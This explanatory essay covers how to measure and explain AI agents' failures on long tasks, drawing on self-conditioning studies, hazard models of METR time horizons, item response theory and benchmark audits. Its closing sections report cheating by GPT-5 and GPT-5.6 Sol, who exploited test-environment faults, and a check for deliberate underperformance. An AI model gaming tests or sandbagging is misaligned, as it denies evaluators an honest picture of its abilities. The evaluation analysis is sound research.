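Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training with rewards for correct answers may make a model less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees. Or the model may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate it.

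Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list that they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 failed with more than six words. These are the results for four leading reasoning models of 2025, with the constant accuracy per step that would produce each length:

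| Model | Steps at 80% success | Equivalent accuracy per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 managed a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in error rate per step would be enough to explain that gap.

Adding numbers is an artificial task. The order doesn't matter, so a model can split the list into parts, and there is only one correct result at each point. In real work, an agent may switch to an equally good plan or undo a mistake. The scoring in this test gave no credit for corrections. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA. They regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

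### Recovering from a wrong turn

If earlier mistakes mislead a model, one remedy is to hide them. Pushkin and Abbé did this with the Checker Jumping puzzle by showing the model only the current position before each move. But a model that can't see its earlier moves can't detect that one of them was wrong, so it can't correct its mistakes.

The puzzle takes 143 moves with 11 checkers on each side. When o4-mini was given one position at a time, it finished 14% of its runs. A 1.4% error rate on every move would give the same result, but the actual errors were concentrated on a few hard moves. Voting on each move raised the completion rate to 76%, and looking eight moves ahead wherever the votes disagreed raised it to 100%.

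Looking ahead helps because a bad move often leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect before committing to the move. Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on the easy moves but more accurate on the hardest ones. GPT-5.2 also showed a benign form of self-conditioning. When it got the first move of a sequence right, it tended to stay accurate for the rest. Hiding the history removes that benefit along with the harm.

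Sometimes a long task fails because of one bad decision near the start. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by following links through a network of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Every question came with a section of the network that contained a route to the answer. An agent that always took the most promising link did much worse as the number of links increased. It usually left the correct route within the first few choices and rarely returned to it.

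Wang and colleagues then made the first choice for the agents. When they forced the correct choice, agents that looked ahead lost their advantage over those that didn't. When they forced a link that looked good but led nowhere, every agent failed. Agents that looked ahead before choosing made their first mistake later and recovered more often.

Wang and colleagues' explanation differs from Sinha and colleagues', who attribute failures on long tasks to errors in carrying out the plan. The two studies also used tasks that differ in how much planning they require, since keeping a running total requires none and the network task is almost entirely planning. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so today's agents may fall into such traps less often. But both causes make success rates fall as tasks get longer, so that decline alone can't show which one is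 responsible.

### A half-life for AI agents

Most real work doesn't divide neatly into steps, so researchers often measure its length in time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and fits a curve to each model's success rate at different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

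A simple model of these results came from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* In the statistics of survival, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far. If an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human working time, its success rate falls like the remaining share of a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

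Here t is the task's length and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. This is the formula sⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which corresponds to a 1.2% chance of failure per minute.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

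Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one number per agent instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from errors. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* notes that cutting the hazard by the same factor at every length extends every horizon by that factor. This would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at the same pace.

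### Predicting 93 minutes and measuring 27

The fixed ratio makes the model easy to check. Ord compared the two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded METR's first pair for GPT-5. METR later added Claude Opus 4.5, with first estimates of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. In minutes:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | 80% horizon measured |
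| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |

All three measured values are below the prediction, and the value for Opus 4.5 is below it by more than a factor of three. With a constant hazard, Opus 4.5 would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks. It completed 80%, so it failed about three times as often as predicted on these short tasks. Kwa and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons, rather than the third that a constant hazard predicts.

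People depart from the constant hazard even more clearly. Those who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave them with 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives.)

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machines. It adds one number, k, to the constant-hazard model:

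P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long a task the agent can do, and k sets how the hazard changes with task length. When k is 1, the hazard is constant. Above 1 it rises, as in a machine that wears out, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time the length doubles. Newer AI models had a larger λ, but k had hardly changed.

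In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant hazard rate was probably wrong. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not enough, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The Weibull model doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's results. With k = 0.6, its 80% horizon should be 15% of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes, but it was 27 minutes, which would require a k of about 0.48. For this reason, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, but Hamilton's fit gave it a k like that of other AI models. Ord was puzzled and suspected noise.

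Part of the problem may come from using human time to measure difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. The success curve is so flat in this range that a small change in the scores can move the 80% horizon a long way. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this range.

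The choice of curve matters most when estimating horizons at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Ord reports that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. He concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

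### Why a falling hazard doesn't settle the cause

METR's curve doesn't establish that agents make fewer errors as they get further into a task. It compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and doesn't show when each run went wrong. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task.

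Suppose that half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 1 hour for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of 8 hours:

| Task length | Success on the hard half | Success on the easy half | Average | Constant hazard, starting from 71% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

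The average success rate falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. An evaluator who saw only the averages would find a k below 1 and might wrongly conclude that the agent gets better as it works.

The horizons METR measured for Opus 4.5 could arise even without random errors. Suppose the model always completes the tasks it can do and always fails the rest. If it can do 80% of the 27-minute tasks and 50% of the 289-minute tasks, it would have the same horizons, and all its failures would be due to capability limits. The curve would also be identical if the model had an 80% chance of completing each 27-minute task and a 50% chance of completing each 289-minute task, but then all its failures would be execution errors.

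Success rates on real work show the same slow decline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents working on the company's own research tasks had a success rate of 46% on those that would take a person 2–4 hours and 35% on those that would take 4–8 hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length would reduce 46% to 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, where a constant hazard would predict 5% for the longer tasks.

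In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. These differences are so large that a slightly different mix of work among the longer tasks could account for much of the slow decline.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task several times distinguishes between the possibilities that a single curve leaves open. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

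All six of GPT-5's runs had the same outcome on about two thirds of tasks. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, that would have happened on only 3% of them. This level of agreement implies that at most about 40% of the variance in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same task, so most of it came from differences between tasks.

If the tasks with mixed results succeeded half the time on average, they accounted for about a third of all failures, and those were execution errors. Six runs are too few to show whether the other failures were capability limits.

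Sorting tasks into these groups at every length would show why success falls. If the model always fails a growing share of tasks but stays reliable on the rest, longer tasks are more likely to contain something it can't do. If it always fails only a few tasks but its success rates gradually fall across all tasks, small errors are the more likely cause.

Evaluators could also combine tasks. Suppose a model completes one task 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. If the second task uses the result of the first, and errors are independent and never corrected, the model should complete both 72% of the time. A lower rate would suggest that length itself lowers performance, for instance through self-conditioning, and a higher rate would suggest that the model repairs earlier mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé cite several studies in which models did worse on combined tasks than multiplying their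 success rates would suggest, and the gap didn't shrink as models grew. The second task has to depend on the first for the pair to count as one longer task, because METR regards 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### The most recent horizons

METR has revised its horizon estimates considerably since first publishing them. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) raised its estimate of the 50% horizon by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Opus 4.5. It later corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

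For newer models, the uncertainty is much larger. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show where its ability ends. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the scoring rules.

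The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

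METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

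OpenAI's success rate of 46% on tasks of 2–4 hours suggests that the 50% horizon on its research work was no more than a few hours in October 2026. That is well below the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real jobs. The comparison is rough, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while a company's research tasks often depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An agent that lacks this knowledge may fail even a short task for reasons unrelated to accumulated errors.

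## Statistical models with separate terms for ability and slips

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people. Psychologists who design exams use a more general method, item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. AI researchers apply it by treating AI systems as test-takers and benchmark tasks as questions. Some versions include a separate term for slips, so they can in principle estimate how many failures are not due to a lack of ability.

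### From one parameter to four

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The modelled probability of a correct answer is 50% when the system's ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 95% when it is three units higher. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers often set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

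The four-parameter model lets the shape of the curve vary from item to item:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a (discrimination) | How sharply success rises with ability | 1 |
| b (difficulty) | The ability at which P is halfway between c and d | 1 |
| c (guessing) | Success rate of a test-taker with almost no ability | 0.25 |
| d (upper limit) | Success rate of an extremely able test-taker | 0.95 |

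The slip rate is 1 − d, here 5%. If F stands for the fraction 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), the formula is the same as P = Fd + (1 − F)c. One can read this as saying that the system is able to do the item with probability F and then passes unless it slips, and that otherwise it guesses. A slip then has probability F(1 − d), and a failure from lack of ability has probability (1 − F)(1 − c). For the example item:

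| System | Success | Failure from a slip | Failure from lack of ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (θ = −1) | 33.3% | 0.6% | 66.1% |
| Strong (θ = 3) | 86.7% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| Very strong (θ = 6) | 94.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

Slips account for less than 1% of the weak system's failures, a third of the strong system's and about 90% of the very strong system's. The same wrong answer is therefore much better evidence that a system lacks the ability when it comes from a weak system.

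However, the slip term covers only errors that persist no matter how far a system's ability exceeds the item's difficulty, so it misses some execution errors. When θ equals b, F is 50%. This could mean that half of the systems at that level can always do the item, or that each of them can do it on half of its attempts. In the second case the failures are execution errors, but the model still treats them as lack of ability.

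A single ability score can also make a specific weakness look like a series of slips, as when a system that is excellent overall but weak in chemistry fails easy chemistry items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a model that addresses this by placing systems and items on a shared map. A system does better on nearby items than its overall ability would predict, and worse on distant ones.

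*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) compared versions with one to four parameters on language model benchmarks and found that adding parameters didn't consistently improve predictions. Its own fitting method did best with four, but with traditional methods, simpler versions sometimes did better.

### How one blink distorts a curve

Psychologists who study perception use almost the same formula. They show an observer a stimulus at several strengths and fit a curve, the psychometric function, to the share of correct responses:

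ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, γ is the guessing rate and λ is the lapse rate, the error rate that remains however strong the stimulus is. In the four-parameter model, γ corresponds to c and 1 − λ to d.

Many researchers used to set the lapse rate λ to zero. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, show how much this can distort the fitted curve. In their example, an observer chooses between two options in a visual detection task, with about 50 trials at each of six stimulus strengths. At the highest strength, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong. That one error cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560 when λ is fixed at zero, but hardly changes it when λ can vary.

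One error has this effect because the curve gave it a probability close to zero. The fitting program looks for the curve that maximizes the sum of the log probabilities of all the responses. An error with a probability of 0.01% contributes −9.2 to that sum, whereas a lapse rate of 2% would raise the error's probability to about 2% and its contribution to about −3.9. Without a lapse rate, the program can make the error more probable only by flattening the curve.

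Wichmann and Hill simulated observers with lapse rates of up to 5%. Ignoring lapses shifted the estimated threshold (the stimulus strength at which F reaches 50%) by up to about 8% of the range of stimuli, and made the estimated slope up to 30% too low. With more data, the bias stayed the same while the margin of error shrank, so the true value often fell outside the 95% confidence interval. They recommend letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06.

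Rating systems for AI models can have the same problem. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats each attempt as a match between a model and a test case, as in chess, with no term for slips. By design, it penalises a model more for failing an easy case than a hard one. In the basic Elo formula, a model rated 400 points above a case has a 91% chance of beating it, and one rated 400 points below has a 9% chance. A model therefore loses ten times as many rating points for failing the easier case as for failing the harder one. That is fair if failing an easy case shows a gap in ability, but it lets a few careless errors pull a strong model's rating down.

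*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out slips. It fits a statistical model with only a and b to several benchmarks and finds that difficulty closely tracks the logarithm of human completion time. Tasks one unit harder take people about 2.3 times as long. Where METR had run a task several times, *BRIDGE* counts it as a success if the AI model passed at least half of the runs. This protects the fit from an occasional slip, but it also treats an AI model that passed three runs out of six the same as one that passed all six.

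### Skills that a system either has or lacks

The DINA ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") model replaces the ability scale with a list of skills and uses a table of which skills each item needs. A test-taker who has all the skills an item needs passes it with probability 1 − s, where s is the slip rate, and one who lacks at least one of them passes with probability g, the guessing rate.

Suppose an item requires reading a table and converting currencies, and 70% of systems have both skills. Systems with both skills slip and fail the item 10% of the time, while the others guess correctly 20% of the time. Slips then cause failures in 0.7 × 10% = 7% of all attempts, and missing skills cause failures in 0.3 × 80% = 24%. So 7 out of 31 failures, or about 23%, are slips. If a system fails three such items, the chance that it has both skills drops to about 0.5%, provided the slips are independent.

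DINA comes closer than the four-parameter model to separating execution errors from capability limits, because it treats a system as either able or unable to do each item. But that classification depends on the list of skills. If the item also requires rounding to the nearest cent and nobody listed that skill, systems that can't round will appear to slip on every attempt, which contradicts the assumption that slips are random.

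### Why the upper limit is hard to estimate

The upper limit d shows up only in the results of systems strong enough to reach the flat top of the curve. Here are two possible curves for an item with no guessing. In the first, a = 1, b = 2 and d = 1, so a strong enough system always passes. In the second, a = 1.15, b = 1.15 and d = 0.6, so even the best systems fail 40% of the time.

| Ability | Success if d = 1 | Success if d = 0.6 |
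| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| −1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 11.9% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 59.3% |

If no system has an ability above 1, an evaluator would need results from thousands of systems at each level to tell the curves apart. Wichmann and Hill warn of the same problem with lapse rates, which can be misleadingly large without data at high performance. Even with good data, they found that the fitted lapse rate was a poor estimate of the true one, because lapses are rare and few occur where they are visible. This didn't matter for their purposes because they wanted only the threshold and slope, but an evaluator counting execution errors needs the lapse rate itself.

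When no system passes a task, the task's difficulty can't be estimated. Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, for this reason. These are the tasks where an evaluator would most want to know whether the failures come from a limit or a fault.

Even a well-estimated d of 0.95 has several possible causes. In an exam, it usually suggests inattention. In a personality questionnaire, according to *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024), it can mean people are hiding a trait. With AI systems, the item may be ambiguous, the grader may sometimes reject correct work, or one of the systems may have a weakness that the others don't share.

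Suppose 20 strong systems attempt an item once each and one fails. Every system may have a 5% slip rate, or one system may always fail. (There is also a 36% chance that 20 systems with a 5% slip rate would all pass, which would hide the slips altogether.) Ten runs per system would separate these explanations. With 10 failures in 200 runs, the evaluator might see:

| Where the 10 failures fall | Likely explanation |
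| --- | --- |
| Spread over eight or nine systems | Slips, or a grader that makes random mistakes |
| All from one system | A limit or a fixed misreading in that system |

Regrading the same answers would show whether the grader made a mistake. If most of the strong systems fail the item on all ten runs, a flawed item is the most likely cause, though the systems may all lack the same ability.

Evaluators also need results on many other items to tell whether a system is careless in general. The standard four-parameter model can't show this directly, because it sets an upper limit for each item, not each system. A limit for each system is easier to estimate than one for each item, since benchmarks usually have far more items than evaluators have systems. If a system fails 20 of 400 very easy items, its failure rate on them is 5%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. But evaluators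 need repeated runs to tell whether the system fails the same 20 items every time.

### Forcing the ceiling to zero or one

A large number of systems can be enough to find faulty items. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of these (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) require choosing the best of several responses. The others are GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K.

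Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from the items on which better models generally did better. They then kept those abilities fixed and fitted a curve to each item, including those already used. They could have ranked items by d, with the lowest as the most suspicious, but 12,357 of the 19,164 fitted items had a d of practically 1 and 151 had a d of practically 0, leaving little to rank within either group. The program also sometimes returned a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled item a d of 0.73, even though stronger models were more likely to reject the official answer.

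Instead, they fit two curves to each item, one with d forced to 1 and the other with d forced to 0, and compare how well they fit:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log probability that the curve gives to each model's result. A positive score means that the results better fit a curve where stronger models are less likely to match the answer key.

Suppose half the models are weak and match the key half the time, and the other half are strong and never match it. With d = 1 the curve can't fall, so the best fit is flat at 25%, which gives ℓ = −0.56. With d = 0 it can drop from 50% to zero, which gives ℓ = −0.35. The score is +0.22, so an auditor would look at this item early.

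The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it fitted. To check them, Land and Bikel had another AI model, GPT-5.4, weigh the arguments of models that agreed with the answer key and models that disagreed. Excluding items where the choice was a matter of taste, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 highest-scoring items to be mislabelled. It judged 81% of all 874 flagged items to be either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

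These percentages are based on GPT-5.4's verdicts, not human ones. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models and may share mistakes with the others, although removing it hardly changed the ranking. Land and Bikel also read the 522 items outside GPQA that scored above 0.05, but they publish verdicts on only a selection and don't say how many they confirmed. The clearly faulty items include a word problem in which two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The answer key gives 150 apples, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options. All 16 MATH items they read offered the same answer twice in different notation.

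The fit excluded items on which every generative model (all models except the six built only to score responses) gave the same answer, because these items contain no information about ability. On 27 of them, every generative model disagreed with the key. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be a matter of taste. On these benchmarks, universal failure therefore indicated a problem with the key rather than a hard question. This is unlikely to hold for a benchmark of research problems, which may be too hard for every current system.

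The method can flag answer keys that are probably right. Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA's keys were right because two experts had to answer each question correctly before it entered the benchmark, but six of its 165 items still got positive scores. On such items, the weaker models seem to guess at random, while the stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong answer that the question writers included as a trap. The method cannot distinguish a mistake shared by strong models from a wrong key, so a flag is only a reason for an expert to check the item.

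The method also needs many models. Of the 100 highest-scoring items, 98% were mislabelled when the method used all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. A much simpler method, which counts how many of the ten best models disagree with the answer key, reached 91.5% on the top 200 items, a few points below the forced-ceiling score.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the answer keys flagged as faulty on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

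The forced-ceiling score does not measure slips. An item that strong models pass 95% of the time fits d = 1 far better than d = 0, so it gets a negative score and passes the audit.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

In item response theory, a task is difficult if systems fail it, whatever the reason. Another approach is to rate how much of each ability a task demands before looking at the results, then check whether the system has that much.

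A measurement layout is a model of this kind that experts build by hand. If an agent has to find a ball behind a wall, they might rate the task's demands by how far the agent has to walk and how long the ball is out of sight. They then specify how the chance of success depends on the gap between each ability and the matching demand. If the task requires both abilities, the chances multiply, so an agent with a 90% chance of managing the walk and a 30% chance of remembering the ball would succeed 27% of the time. A program then estimates the abilities that best explain the agent's results on many such tasks. The model can also include a slip term.

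The drawback is the work involved. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, note that such approaches need experts to build the models and rate every task. Their own method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has a language model do the rating, following written instructions with examples. It uses 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more:

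| Scales | What they rate |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | Cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds |
| 5 | Knowledge of different fields |
| 2 | Atypicality (how unusual the task is) and volume (how much there is of it) |

For example, a question about where a girl will look for a marble someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

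Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models. A model's ability score on each scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the method predicts failure because the model's second ability is below the task's demand. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, predictions based on these ratings were right about 88% of the time on new tasks, for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This was more accurate than earlier methods, but the size of the achievement depends on how often the models pass. If a model passes 80% of the tasks, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time.

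A failure on a task within a system's predicted ability may still reflect a limit rather than an execution error. The ability scores mark a 50% chance of success, so failures on tasks just below them are common. As with METR's time horizons, the 50% doesn't show whether those failures are execution errors or limits. Even a predicted success rate of 95% leaves 5% of tasks on which the system may always fail, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or because the task needs something that none of the 18 scales covers.

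A failure on a question that demands more than the model's predicted ability can also be an execution error. Zhou and colleagues include the volume scale because some benchmarks make questions harder by bundling simple ones. A model that rarely gets a single addition wrong may often fail a set of ten, because each addition is another chance to make an error, although the set needs no more mathematical ability than one sum. ADeLe can learn to predict such failures from the high volume rating, but they are still execution errors, because the model can do the task and often does.

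The predictions are most useful for deciding which failures to examine first. Suppose a system fails 50 of 1,000 tasks on which its predicted chance of success was 95%. Running each of those 50 another ten times would take 500 runs, compared with 10,000 for the whole set. Any task it then passes was within its ability, provided the pass is genuine. The tasks it fails all ten times are the ones to check for a wrong answer key, a missing file or a required ability missing from the ratings.

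## Sorting failures by reading the record of each run

A system may fail a task in all ten attempts because it lacks the ability, or because the same tool is broken each time. The scores are the same in both cases, but the records of the runs often show the difference. An agent's record lists each command it issued, the result and, for many models, some of the written reasoning in between. Reviewers, who may be people or other AI models, read the record to decide what went wrong and whether the failure should count against the system.

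### METR's three classes of failure

In 2024, METR published guidelines for measuring the most that a model can do, which is what a risk assessor needs to know. Evaluators first give the model good tools and some basic training in using them. They run it on a practice set of tasks, read the failures and fix the main causes. Then they run it on a separate test set and score each remaining failure according to its class:

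| Class | Test | Example | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | An easy fix would work on nearly all tasks, and the failure has nothing to do with underlying ability | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix the problem and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn what it needs | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Failure |
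| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might cause failures on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice set and count what remains as failures |

Bugs are always spurious under these rules. Bad habits are harder to classify, and METR suggests three signs that a habit is spurious. An attentive person who knows nothing about the subject could spot and correct the mistake, a language model could learn to recognise it, and it keeps happening in the same direction. For example, a little training might stop a model from always assuming a task is easier than it is. But if a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need, METR counts the resulting failures as real.

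METR's classes therefore don't match the division into capability limits and execution errors. A spurious failure that happens on every run is a capability limit until someone fixes its cause, while a real failure can happen on one run and not the next. The two divisions differ because METR wants to know what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, not what it can do now.

The three ways of scoring a spurious failure also give different scores. Suppose an agent passes 40% of tasks when its equipment works, and reviewers find 20 spurious failures on tasks of ordinary difficulty. Rerunning those tasks would add about 8 successes, while counting them as successes would add 20. A rerun also tests the reviewers' claim that the fix was easy.

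METR warned that it hadn't carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the classes are natural groupings. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *Resources*, which introduces the guidelines, adds that reviewers can overestimate ability by wrongly excusing failures, or underestimate it by missing problems that were easy to fix.

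### How METR's practice has changed

By 2025, AI models were doing much of the reading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

People still read failed runs. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding model, in November 2025, its staff reviewed many failures by an earlier version of the model. Some looked like genuine failures. Others came from tasks that had ambiguous instructions or assumed the agent had something it lacked. The 2024 guidelines would have allowed METR to count this second group as successes, but it counted them as failures in its main estimate of the 50% time horizon and separately reported how the estimate changed without seven problem tasks.

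Removing the seven tasks lengthened the model's horizon by about 28%. GPT-5's horizon grew by about the same proportion, which would take it from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 55 minutes. The faulty tasks made both models look weaker than they were but barely affected the comparison between them.

The scoring of suspicious successes matters far more for some newer models. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

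| Treatment of runs judged to be cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating runs as failures, but the result then depends heavily on which runs the reviewers catch. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The figure of 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced a different horizon.

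A run in which the model took a forbidden shortcut is a poor test of its ability, much like a refusal. The model might have been able to complete the task honestly, or it might have cheated because it couldn't. If it cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest, leaving those runs out will overstate its ability. Rerunning the same tasks with the shortcuts closed would be more informative than any of the three calculations. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

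### When the equipment fails

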